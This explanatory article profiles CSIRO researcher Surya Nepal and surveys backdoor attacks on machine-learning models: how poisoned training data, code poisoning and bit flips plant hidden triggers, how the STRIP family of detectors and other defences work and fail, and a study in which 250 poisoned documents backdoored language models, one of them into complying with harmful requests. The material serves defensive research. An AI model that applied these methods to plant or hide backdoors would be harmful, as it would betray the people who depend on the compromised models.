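# Surya Nepal on backdoor attacks and the security of machine learning

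## Who Surya Nepal is and what a backdoor in a neural network is

Surya Nepal is a computer scientist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. He works on cybersecurity and has studied attacks on machine-learning systems, especially backdoors, since the late 2010s. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. It appears only when an input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or sound chosen by the attacker. The model behaves normally on all other inputs.

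Nepal studied engineering in Surat, India, and at the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand. He took his PhD at RMIT University in Australia in 2000 and joined CSIRO that year. In a 2025 talk, *The Evolution of Cybersecurity Research at CSIRO*, he traced two decades of work that began with web services and moved through cloud computing, social networks and the Internet of Things before reaching AI and quantum computing. Much of the early work was about trust. He worked on a "Trust Extension Device" with John Zic, Dongxi Liu and others, and on TrustStore, a secure distributed storage system, with a team that included Paul Greenfield and Shiping Chen. Later projects dealt with trust in online services and social networks. In the slides, Nepal thanks students and staff and says only that he was "involved in some capacity" in the work presented.

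As of August 2026, CSIRO's staff profile *Dr Surya Nepal* describes him as a Senior Principal Research Scientist who leads the Cybersecurity and Quantum Systems group, which has more than 40 researchers and as many students. He is a Fellow of the engineering society IEEE and holds an adjunct chair at UNSW and an honorary one at Macquarie University. He is also a theme leader at the Responsible AI Research Centre, a joint venture of CSIRO and Adelaide University. Adelaide University's *Responsible AI Research Centre* lists him with Simon Lucey under "Tackling misinformation". That theme is not closely related to backdoors and covers tracing the origin of AI-generated content and checking whether it is authentic.

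Nearly all of Nepal's backdoor research is joint work. Yansong Gao, who then worked at both Nanjing University of Science and Technology and Data61, CSIRO's digital research arm, is first author of the two main papers. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to detect triggers in the inputs to a running model, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the field. Damith Ranasinghe co-wrote the first and has since worked with Nepal on testing firmware, the software built into devices. Hyoungshick Kim, of Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea and Data61, co-wrote the second. Sharif Abuadbba, who, according to CSIRO's *Sharif Abuadbba*, leads Data61's Distributed Systems Security team, joined Gao and Nepal on a 2024 paper about a backdoor that evades existing defences.

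### How a classifier reaches an answer

Most of this research began with image classifiers. The model takes in an image as a list of pixel brightnesses and outputs a probability for each possible class. The class with the highest probability is its answer. For MNIST, a standard practice set of handwritten digits, the input is 784 numbers (28 by 28 pixels) and the output is ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

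A stack of layers lies between the two. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds a set of constants called biases, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function: aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where aᵢ is the output of layer i. A last step, the softmax, rescales the final numbers so that they add up to one. The weights and biases are the model's parameters. The digit model in the STRIP paper is small, with 80,758 parameters.

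Training sets the values of the parameters θ. The trainer starts with images xᵢ and their correct labels zᵢ, and picks a loss function L that measures how far the model's output for an image is from its label. An algorithm then adjusts θ in small steps to make the total loss, Σ L(F_θ(xᵢ), zᵢ), as small as it can. Nobody writes a rule for telling a 7 from a 1. The sum has no term for whether a label is true, so training fits the parameters to the labels even when some are false.

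### Planting a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used that gap in *BadNets*. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), counts theirs as the first backdoor attack by data poisoning, which means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. The attacker copies some of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, changes their labels to the class he wants, adds them to the training set and trains as usual. The trigger is the one thing those images reliably share, so the easiest way for the algorithm to reduce the loss on them is to associate the trigger with the false label.

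Gu and colleagues compare a backdoored model to two networks side by side, one recognising digits and the other detecting only the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the first network whenever the second finds the trigger. The customer usually specifies the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network and has to find weights that make one ordinary network do both jobs. On MNIST, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger, this worked for all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the attacker's label. Some of the first-layer filters, small grids of weights that scan the image for local shapes, had become detectors for the trigger.

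The stop sign, the field's standard example, comes from the same paper. Gu and colleagues trained a detector on 8,612 pictures of American road signs, some with a Post-it-sized image of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower added to the sign. The resulting models classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with these triggers as speed-limit signs. The team then put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test covered only one sign on one day, but it shows that a physical trigger can still work when photographed.

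The other standard example is a pair of glasses. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), working at the same time as the BadNets team, wanted a face-recognition system to mistake anyone wearing a particular pair for a chosen person, such as an employee with access to most of a building. They compare this to a traditional software backdoor, malicious code that lets in anyone who types a secret password. Their attacker knows nothing about the model and sees none of the genuine training data. Adding around 50 poisoned images to a training set of some 600,000 was enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) rebuilt a sunglasses version using the YouTube Aligned Face dataset. Their model correctly identified 97.8% of clean faces, and the sunglasses triggered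 the backdoor every time.

### Why accuracy tests miss it

A customer normally judges a model by its accuracy on images held back from training. Those images don't contain the trigger, so the hidden behaviour doesn't affect the score.

To explain STRIP, Gao and colleagues built a digit classifier with a backdoor. They stamped a nine-pixel square in the bottom right corner of 600 of the 50,000 training digits and relabelled all 600 as 7. The trained model classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, but with the square added, it classified 99.86% of digits as 7, whatever the digit was. A trigger that works regardless of the rest of the input is called input-agnostic. A model that the team trained on the same task without the backdoor scored 98.62% on clean digits. The difference in accuracy probably means nothing, but a buyer choosing between the two models on accuracy would have picked the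 backdoored one.

Backdoors sometimes lower a model's accuracy on clean inputs. In the road-sign experiment, the model with the bomb trigger averaged 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for a model without a backdoor. On speed-limit signs, its accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 88.3%. Someone who checked each class might have become suspicious if they had a model without a backdoor for comparison, but people who outsource training generally do so because they cannot produce such a model themselves.

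Trying out triggers might work for the nine-pixel square, but only if the buyer already knows the trigger's size and shape. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 512 patterns and 676 places to put them. That makes about 346,000 candidates, which a computer could work through on so small a model. But the real trigger may be of any size, shape and colour, anywhere in the picture, and there is no list of all the glasses and stickers an attacker might have chosen.

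### Data poisoning and adversarial examples

Poisoning the training data is one way to plant a backdoor, but people have also used it for simpler attacks. NIST uses the term "availability" poisoning for attacks that lower a model's performance across the board. An early example fed spam filters training messages full of words from legitimate mail, which made the filters block good messages. Such attacks usually show up in ordinary performance figures because they are meant to lower performance. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few specific inputs chosen during training. A backdoor also leaves general accuracy intact, but the attacker can use it repeatedly by adding a mark to new inputs. An attacker who controls the whole training process can also create a backdoor without poisoned data by setting the model's weights by hand.

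An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in honest models. The attacker, often with full access to the model's parameters, works out a change that makes the model misclassify the input. The change is usually tiny and works only on that input.

Backdoor attacks and adversarial examples are often confused because they can use the same props. NIST describes adversarial examples that use printed eyeglass frames against face recognition and black and white stickers on road signs. The pattern on the frames has to exploit weaknesses the model already has, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses any pair of reading glasses and alters the model to respond to them. The STRIP paper adds that backdoors are easier to use in the physical world, where a camera may not register a faint perturbation. That is a fair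 generalisation, but the frames and stickers show that adversarial examples can work there too.

The universal adversarial patch, a single computed pattern that fools an untampered model on many different inputs, is the hardest case to classify. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor in their survey because it has a similar effect, although nobody planted anything in the model. They distinguish it from a real backdoor by how much control the attacker has. The patch depends on the model, whereas the attacker can choose any pattern as a backdoor trigger. Triggers also usually succeed much more often. Someone who only saw a model misread a sign with a sticker on it could not tell whether the sticker was an adversarial patch or a backdoor trigger.

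### Who can plant one, and what the buyer can check

Training a large network takes a lot of computing power, so many organisations pay someone else to do it or start from a model that already exists. BadNets sets out what can go wrong in each case. (The 2020 survey adds several other routes.)

A customer who outsources training sends the trainer a description of the network and a set of training data, and gets parameters back. He accepts them if their accuracy on his own held-out data reaches a target. Before returning them, a dishonest trainer can tamper with the training however he likes, for example by adding images, changing labels or altering the settings. Even an honest trainer may have a dishonest employee or may have bought bad data. Chen and colleagues point out that because a backdoor needs only a few dozen images, one compromised member of a data-collection team is enough to plant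 it.

The other customer downloads a pretrained model and adapts it, typically by retraining the last few layers for a new task. A backdoor can survive this retraining in a weaker form. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model for American signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish ones. The new model got 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of triggered ones right, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a Swedish model built from an American model without a backdoor. When the attackers amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger by a factor of 20 before releasing the American model, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The trigger still made the Swedish model less reliable, but it no longer caused the specific error the attacker had chosen.

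Downloading a pretrained model also gives attackers an opening. In 2017 the most popular source of pretrained image models was the Caffe Model Zoo, a public wiki page that linked to 39 of them. Many entries came with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that users could confirm they had received what the uploader posted. The BadNets team found 22 entries with no hash. For one popular model the published hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned this. The team suspected the uploader had made an honest mistake. Even a matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since someone posted it, so an attacker can upload a backdoored model with a correct hash.

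A buyer who has the model files has every parameter and can run any input he likes. He does not have the poisoned images, since no attacker would ship those, and he does not know the trigger. Without the images or the trigger, the parameters are hard to interpret. BadNets located the neurons responsible in a road-sign model by comparing its activity on clean and triggered images, which is possible only for someone who already has the trigger. Later methods try to work without the trigger, but NIST notes that they generally assume it is a fixed pattern, and that one of the more general methods requires training thousands of comparison models first.

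Language models may be easier to search for backdoors in one respect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoning data and can be prompted to repeat parts of it, including the trigger. Its scanner collects these fragments and ranks them as candidate triggers, and it kept false alarms low on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the backdoor produces one fixed response, and Microsoft warns against treating it as a "silver bullet". It also needs the model files, whereas a customer who rents a model over the internet has only his inputs and the model's answers. STRIP was designed for roughly that situation. It needs the model's output probabilities and a small set of clean examples, but no access to the network's internals.

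## Detecting triggers at run time: STRIP and STRIP-ViTA

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", checks each input while the model is in use. It distorts copies of the input and measures how the model's predictions change. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with the digit model described above, in which a small square in the corner makes the model classify almost every digit as a 7. They blended an image of a clean 8 with images of a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, one at a time, and the model's predictions varied. When they added the square to the 8 and repeated the blends, the model predicted 7 every time.

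Attackers want input-agnostic triggers because they work on any face or road sign. But a trigger strong enough to override the rest of one picture will usually also override a second picture blended into it, so the prediction stays the same. A clean image has no such feature, so its prediction changes depending on what is blended in. STRIP detects triggers by this difference, which makes more effective triggers easier to detect.

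### How the check works

The model's owner needs a small set of clean images. For each incoming input x, STRIP makes N copies and blends each one with an image drawn at random from that set. The model classifies all the blends along with x itself. For the nth blend it returns a probability yᵢ for each class i, and STRIP calculates the entropy of those probabilities in bits:

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

If the model gives two classes 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives one class 99% and another 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and if it gives one class 100%, the entropy is zero. With ten classes, the maximum is about 3.3 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over the N blends, H = (1/N) Σ Hₙ, and flags x if H is at or below a threshold.

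The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend separately, whereas the digit example shows answers that differ between blends. If a model classified four blends of a clean input as 5, 3, 0 and 7 with complete certainty, the average entropy would be zero and STRIP would wrongly flag the input. The method works because blending usually leaves the model unsure. This seems less true of MNIST digits, where clean inputs had an average entropy of only about 0.2 bits, than of CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, where the average was about 1 bit.

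The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that a detector wrongly flags, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs that it lets through. The owner has no triggered inputs, so he can set only the FRR. He measures the entropy of his clean inputs, assumes that the values follow a normal distribution, and sets the threshold so that the share expected to fall below it equals the chosen FRR.

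For one CIFAR10 model, the clean inputs had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold for an FRR of 1% is about 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27. Gao and colleagues used 0.28. The owner cannot measure the resulting FAR because they have no triggered inputs.

The normal distribution is an approximation, since entropy cannot be negative. On MNIST, an FRR of 0.05% would have required a threshold below zero, which no input's entropy could reach.

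### What the tests found

The team backdoored models for three tasks. MNIST and CIFAR10 were two of them, and the third was GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. For each combination of task and trigger they ran 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs, with 100 blends per input. These are the results at an FRR of 1%:

| Data | Trigger | Mean clean entropy | Standard deviation | Threshold | FAR |
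|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nine-pixel square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | Heart as large as the image | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 0% |

Gao and colleagues write that an FRR of 1% always kept the FAR below 1%, but in their own results for the MNIST square it gave a FAR of 1.85%, or 37 of 2,000 triggered digits. They had to accept an FRR of 3% to bring the FAR below 1%, to 0.75%. They also give an overall average FAR of 0.46%, which appears to be 1.85% divided by four. The average over all five tests is 0.37%, so this error makes STRIP look slightly worse than it was.

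On CIFAR10, entropy clearly separated clean images from triggered ones. With the small pattern, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029, and the highest of any triggered image was below 0.00000001. A shallower network with about 70% accuracy did less well, with an FAR of 0.6% at an FRR of 1%.

They also tried triggers that might be harder to catch. A 90% transparent pattern, almost invisible to a person, got past STRIP 0.1% of the time at an FRR of 0.5%. A see-through Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image never got past it, although the lowest entropy for a clean input (0.0035) was only slightly above the highest for a triggered input (0.0024). For a model with ten triggers, one for each class, the worst-case FAR was 0.1%.

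The check takes extra time because the model has to classify every blend. On GTSRB, ten blends were enough to separate all the triggered signs from all the clean ones. Making the blends took 0.1 ms and classifying them took 6.025 ms. This added 6.125 ms to the 4.63 ms for the ordinary prediction, so each sign took about 2.3 times as long as it would without the check. The owner can choose the number of blends, N, without any triggered inputs, by raising it until the standard deviation of the clean entropies settles. The model can also classify the blends in parallel.

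### Neural Cleanse and SentiNet

Two other defences of the period also needed no triggered samples. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, inspects the model before anyone uses it. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that would push every input into that class. A class that needs an unusually small change is suspect, because a trigger is such a change. The search can also recover something like the trigger. However, Neural Cleanse needs more computation as the number of classes grows, and it does worse on large triggers. Its threshold also depends on reference models that the user has to train, which is a problem for anyone who outsourced training.

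SentiNet, by Chou and colleagues, also checks inputs at run time. It finds the part of an image that most influences the prediction, cuts it out and pastes it onto other images. If the model then misclassifies those images too, with high confidence, SentiNet flags the input. The method requires the piece to be fairly small. Its reported FAR of 5.74% and FRR of 6.04% were well above STRIP's, but the two teams used different datasets, so the rates are not directly comparable.

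STRIP is simpler than either, needs less computation, and is less sensitive to the size of the trigger. But it can detect a backdoor only once someone has used the trigger, while Neural Cleanse lets users reject a backdoored model before deploying it.

### Triggers that work on some classes only

STRIP depends on the trigger being input-agnostic, and Gao and colleagues say the method is not effective against class-specific triggers. In one test on CIFAR10, they built a backdoor meant to work on seven of the ten classes, including airplanes, cats and frogs. The trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending probably interferes with such a trigger, because an airplane mixed with a truck has features of a class the trigger was not meant to work on.

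The triggered images still had a visibly different spread of entropies from the clean ones. But an owner would need some triggered images to set a threshold that used this difference, and STRIP assumes the owner has none. The team thought Neural Cleanse and SentiNet had the same weakness.

They also tried an attack meant to give clean and triggered inputs similar entropies. They detected it because the entropies of the clean inputs became abnormally high and no longer followed a normal distribution.

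### Extending the method to text and sound

The 2019 STRIP experiments covered only images. Sentences can't be meaningfully blended, so a version for other kinds of data needed new ways to damage the input. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced STRIP-ViTA (for vision, text and audio) in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*. It uses the same entropy formula as STRIP. Yeonjae Kim, the second author, did the work as a visiting student at Data61.

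For text, the method replaces 70% of the words in each copy. It ranks the words of a randomly drawn clean text by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words frequent in one text but rare in others. It then puts the top-ranked words in random positions in the copy. These words are the best indicators of a text's subject, so they disturb the prediction more than random words would.

The trigger has to survive this treatment. In the test on IMDB film reviews, it was seven unrelated words at fixed positions in a 100-word text. Each word has a 30% chance of surviving, so the average copy keeps about two of the seven, which was evidently enough in most cases. A one-word trigger would disappear from most copies. In the team's tests on another dataset, longer triggers gave a lower FAR. Short triggers also worked less well for the attacker, with a single word succeeding only about 70% of the time.

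IMDB posed a further problem because it has only two classes, positive and negative. If the replacement words for a negative review come from another negative review, the prediction is unlikely to change, and a clean input looks like one with a trigger. STRIP-ViTA therefore draws the replacements from the class opposite to the model's prediction. At an FRR of 3%, this cut the FAR from 10.3% to 2.05%.

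Adapting the method to audio took less new design because it adds a randomly chosen clean recording to the input, much as STRIP adds one image to another. The test model recognised spoken digits, and the trigger resembled background noise.

For images, the team showed that the blending pictures can come from a different task than the model's own. They checked a CIFAR10 model with traffic signs and a traffic-sign model with CIFAR10 photographs, and the FAR was 0% for both. The result was worse on a backdoored model that the Neural Cleanse team had released, with a FAR of 7.3% at an FRR of 3%. That model's trigger worked only 97.44% of the time.

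The headline results for text and audio are average FARs of 1.1% and 3.55%, both at an FRR of 3%. Neither matches the detailed results. The team tested three text models, one on IMDB and two on consumer complaints about financial products. The models' FARs were 2.05%, 3.50% and 0.15%, which average 1.9%, or 1.1% without the 3.50%.

The 3.55% FAR for audio comes from one of two networks. The other, which worked on spectrograms (pictures of the sound's frequencies over time), had an FAR of 5.45%. The 3.55% also excludes triggered recordings that failed to fool the model, and including them would raise it to 5.30%. Excluding those recordings is defensible, since they do no harm, but leaving the second network out of an "average" is harder to justify.

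Gao, Kim and colleagues repeat both averages in the abstract of the 2022 journal version but qualify the claim about images. According to the 2019 abstract, the FRR and FAR were "always" 0%. The 2022 abstract limits this to attacks with a high success rate, which fits the result on the Neural Cleanse model better.

Even with corrected averages, these are good results for a method that needs no retraining. But an FRR of 3% is high where triggers are rare. A bank that checked 10,000 genuine complaints a day would flag about 300 of them. Lowering the FRR to 1% would reduce that to about 100, but the FAR on the three text models would then be between 6.1% and 19.6%. The extra time also varied widely. The check took 49.33 ms for a film review, compared with 11.77 ms for the prediction itself, and 2.56 ms for a spoken digit, compared with 1.58 ms.

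### Later tests

Teams proposing their own defences ran several of the later tests, and they have some reason to pick attacks that older methods handle badly. The tests are still informative because they cover triggers and models that the original experiments did not.

In *TIJO*, Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) tested STRIP-ViTA on models that answer questions about pictures. The backdoors activated only when the attacker put both a patch in the image and a particular word in the question. With STRIP-ViTA set to reject 10% of clean inputs (the FRR), it missed 67% of triggered inputs (the FAR) when it replaced 30% of the words in the question, 65% when it replaced half, and 77% when it replaced its usual 70%.

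This failure is more worrying than the one with class-specific triggers because a two-key trigger is meant to work on any picture and any question, so it is input-agnostic, as STRIP requires. STRIP may fail because both keys have to remain after the input is altered. Replacing many words often removes the key in the question, while replacing few leaves clean questions largely intact, so their answers change less. Sur and colleagues ran the test to see how hard these triggers are to detect, not as a direct comparison with their own method, which inspects models before use.

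Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), from Nepal's own team, also found that none of eleven existing defences, including STRIP, was robust against what they call a "horizontal class" backdoor. They presented the paper, *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, in 2024.

The most useful recent comparison for audio is more favourable to STRIP. In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested STRIP and three other older detectors against seven backdoors in a model that identifies speakers by voice. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. STRIP averaged 90.39%, and the new method, STEP, averaged 97.92%. Two of the other older detectors scored about 50%, and the third did worse than guessing.

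STRIP's average combines very different results for different kinds of trigger. STRIP scored at least 99.97% when the trigger was an added sound, such as a tone or a clip of environmental noise, but only about 76% when it was the echo of a particular room or a change in the speaker's emotional tone. For those two attacks, FAR and FRR were both about 30% when the threshold was set to make them equal.

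Wang and colleagues explain that the model can still detect an added sound after mixing, but an echo or a tone of voice runs through the whole recording and may be lost when a second speaker is mixed in. STEP therefore adds an opposite check, which makes small changes that should not matter, such as resampling the recording, and looks for answers that change too easily. STEP needs only the model's final label, while STRIP needs the probabilities.

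STRIP's results were much more uneven on computer-use agents, which take a screenshot and an instruction and reply with an action, such as a click at a certain point. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, adapted STRIP to one such agent and tested it against five kinds of backdoor, with an FRR of about 1%. STRIP caught 93.7% of the steps in which an icon in the corner made the agent click a fixed spot. It caught at most 16.9% of the steps for each of the other four kinds.

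One of those four used the same icon but made the agent type a string of text instead of clicking. Since the visible trigger was the same, the drop must be related to the action the backdoor causes or to how the adapted method scores it. The new IDEA detector caught at least 89.8% of triggered steps for every kind, though under a different test procedure. It checks how much the action depends on the instruction and how much on a single region of the screen, and it needs access to the model's internals.

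STRIP cannot be applied directly to language models that generate open-ended text. It was built for classifiers, which give each damaged copy of an input one set of probabilities over a fixed list of classes. A chatbot produces a long sequence of tokens, or word pieces, and chooses each from a very large vocabulary. Replacing 70% of the words in a prompt changes the question, and there is no short list of labels on which to compare the replies. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists STRIP-ViTA among test-time defences, but the text models in the original experiments were small classifiers with two or ten labels. The method might still suit a language model used as a classifier, for instance to sort complaints.

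For open-ended output, researchers still look for unusual certainty, but without making damaged copies of the input. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a backdoored language model produces the attacker's chosen text with abnormally high and steady confidence. Their detector tracks each token's probability as the model writes and raises an alarm when the probabilities stay too high over a run of tokens. It needs no extra queries, so it adds almost no delay.

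## The 2020 survey, distributed training and adversarial examples

STRIP is one of 27 defences that Gao and colleagues compare in their 2020 survey. Nepal is the seventh of its eight authors. The survey lists six routes by which a backdoor can get into a model. The route determines what the attacker can change and what the victim can check.

| Route | What the attacker can change | Main obstacle for the attacker | Attack success |
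|---|---|---|---|
| Code poisoning | A public software library for training models | Sees neither the data nor the model | High |
| Outsourcing | The data, the training process and the parameters | Has to keep the architecture the customer ordered | Very high |
| Pretrained model | The model, before the victim adapts it | Does not control the retraining | Medium |
| Data collection | Some of the training examples | Does not control the training | Medium |
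| Collaborative learning | The data and updates of some participants | Honest participants' updates dilute his | High |
| After deployment | The parameters of a running model | Has to get into the machine's memory | Medium |

Code poisoning needs the least access and could affect the most people. An attacker who alters the part of a library that calculates the loss can give every model trained with it a second, hidden task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated this with a model for counting the faces in a photo, which also learned to recognise particular people. This code can be tens of thousands of lines long, so few users would notice the change.

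A pretrained model can carry a backdoor for a class it does not have yet. The survey's example is a face-recognition model with a backdoor for Elon Musk that stays dormant until a company builds on the model and adds him to the people it recognises. Neural Cleanse misses this backdoor because it checks only the model's existing classes. But the attack almost always fails if the company also retrains some earlier layers.

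An attacker who can only contribute data has to get it past anyone who inspects it. Inspectors might notice the false labels in the BadNets attack, so later attackers kept the labels correct. One method exploits the software that shrinks pictures to the size a model expects. A human reviewer sees a sheep in the full-size picture and approves it, but the model trains on the shrunken version, which shows a wolf.

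Attacks on a deployed model avoid every check made before deployment. In one study, changing just 84 bits out of the 88 million that stored an image classifier's parameters was enough to create a backdoor. The researchers worked out which bits to change but did not carry out the memory attack that would change them.

### Which defences fail where

Gao and colleagues divide defences into four classes. "Blind" removal treats every model as if it had a backdoor. Offline inspection examines the training data or the model before use, and online inspection, which includes STRIP, examines inputs or the model's activity during use. The fourth class repairs a model after a check has found a backdoor.

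Blind removal can damage clean models. Fine-pruning, for example, deletes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the model, which often reduces accuracy. Another method adds noise to copies of each input and takes a majority vote of the predictions. It restored the correct answer for about 90% of triggered MNIST digits but only about 50% of triggered CIFAR10 images.

Inspecting training data helps only when the defender has the poisoned data, which in practice means attacks made through data collection. Defenders can inspect the model in more cases, but this can take a lot of computation. One method trains 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones to learn the difference between them.

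Defenders usually repair a backdoored model by reconstructing the trigger and retraining the model on triggered images with correct labels. If the reconstruction is inaccurate, the real trigger may still work. In the worst case on CIFAR10, it still worked about half the time after a repair based on Neural Cleanse. A later method reduced this to 9.1%, but the defender had to know the trigger's size and shape.

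The survey concludes that no defence works against every attack and that defence research is far behind. Most methods fail on large or class-specific triggers, and many work only on images. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can also train the backdoor to avoid it, as researchers had already done against both STRIP and Neural Cleanse. The authors rate their own work alongside that of others, and their method STRIP is the only one they rate as needing no machine-learning expertise.

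They recommend that organisations train critical models in-house. Those that cannot should get several models from unconnected suppliers and accept an answer only when most of the models agree, since two attackers are unlikely to choose the same trigger.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, use three scenarios where Gao and colleagues use six routes. The victim gets a dataset, a training service or a finished model from someone else. The attacker's control increases from the first scenario to the third, while the defender's decreases, so a defence designed for someone who has only the finished model also works for someone who controls the training. Gao and colleagues' routes are not ordered this way, but they have separate categories for poisoned software and attacks on deployed models, which do not fit neatly into the three scenarios.

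Li and colleagues also distinguish empirical defences, which have worked in tests, from certified ones, which come with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, such as a limit on how much the trigger changes the input, and a trigger such as a pair of glasses can easily exceed that limit.

### Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

Most of the attacks in both surveys target image classifiers. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of public web text, which anyone can add to. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage.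 The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

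The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The extra text did not protect the larger models. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model was the least affected, with a rise of about 240, compared with at least 400 for the others.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with such requests. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well the backdoor worked.

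This does not mean that 250 web pages would be enough to backdoor a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that follows. In another experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A 13-billion-parameter model is also small by current standards, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any pages into the training data, since an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer instead of adding more.

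The result weakens the 2020 survey's advice. Models from two unconnected companies that train on the same web pages could have the same backdoor, and so give the same wrong answer. Training in-house would not help either if the text came from the web.

### How federated and split learning work

In federated learning, participants keep their data and send model updates to a server that combines them. Google has used it to train word prediction on people's phones. In each round, the server sends the current model to the participants, or clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the new parameters. The server then averages them, typically giving more weight to clients with more data:

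wₜ₊₁ = Σ (sₖ/s) wₜᵏ

Here wₜᵏ is the set of parameters that client k returns in round t, sₖ is the number of training examples it has, and s is the total number of examples. The server sends out the averaged model and the next round begins.

The server has no access to what people type, so it cannot check the data for poison. A malicious client can train on poisoned data or tamper with its parameters directly. Averaging should dilute the change, but the attacker can enlarge it to offset this. In an experiment that Gao and colleagues describe, one client did this in one round and the trigger then worked 100% of the time, though the backdoor faded as training continued.

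This is hard to defend against because most defences need some clean data, which the server does not have. DeepInspect, the one surveyed defence that needs none, first reconstructs training data from the model, which partly defeats the purpose of federated learning. Some systems also show the server only the total of the updates, which makes a malicious update even harder to find.

In a paper for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Viet Vo, Nepal and others studied poisoning by a limited number of malicious clients in clustered federated learning, where the server groups clients with similar data and trains a separate model for each group. A few malicious clients in the same group make up a larger share of that group than they would of the whole population.

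Split learning divides the network between a client and a server. The client runs its data through the first few layers and sends the resulting numbers, or activations, to the server along with the correct labels. The server runs the remaining layers, calculates the loss and adjusts those layers. It then sends back the gradient, which shows how the loss depends on the activations, and the client uses this to adjust the first layers. When there are several clients, they take turns.

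The client does less computation than in federated learning, and the server receives neither the raw data nor the client's layers. But a malicious client can still supply poisoned data, and the activations may reveal the data they were computed from. In medical uses, the labels may also be sensitive because they can be diagnoses.

### Tests on small devices

Nepal co-wrote two 2020 papers on how well these methods work in practice. *End-to-End Evaluation of Federated Learning and Split Learning for Internet of Things* (2020) compares them on classifying heartbeats in ECG recordings into five types and recognising spoken digits. Models trained with all the data in one place scored 97.78% on the heartbeats and 85.29% on the digits.

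The team simulated up to 100 clients. When some clients had far more data than others (in one test, they ranged from 48 to 3,855 recordings), split learning needed fewer rounds to reach its best accuracy. Both methods lost accuracy when there were many clients.

Split learning did much worse when each client had only some of the classes. On the heartbeat task, its accuracy stayed at about 22.65% when clients had three beat types or fewer. Four of the five types each make up 22.65% of the dataset, so the model was probably predicting the same type for every recording. Federated learning was slow and erratic in these conditions but usually still learned, probably because it combines what all the clients have learned in every round, while a split model moves from one client to the next and forgets earlier classes. This could be a serious problem for wearable heart monitors, since one person's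 monitor might record mostly normal beats.

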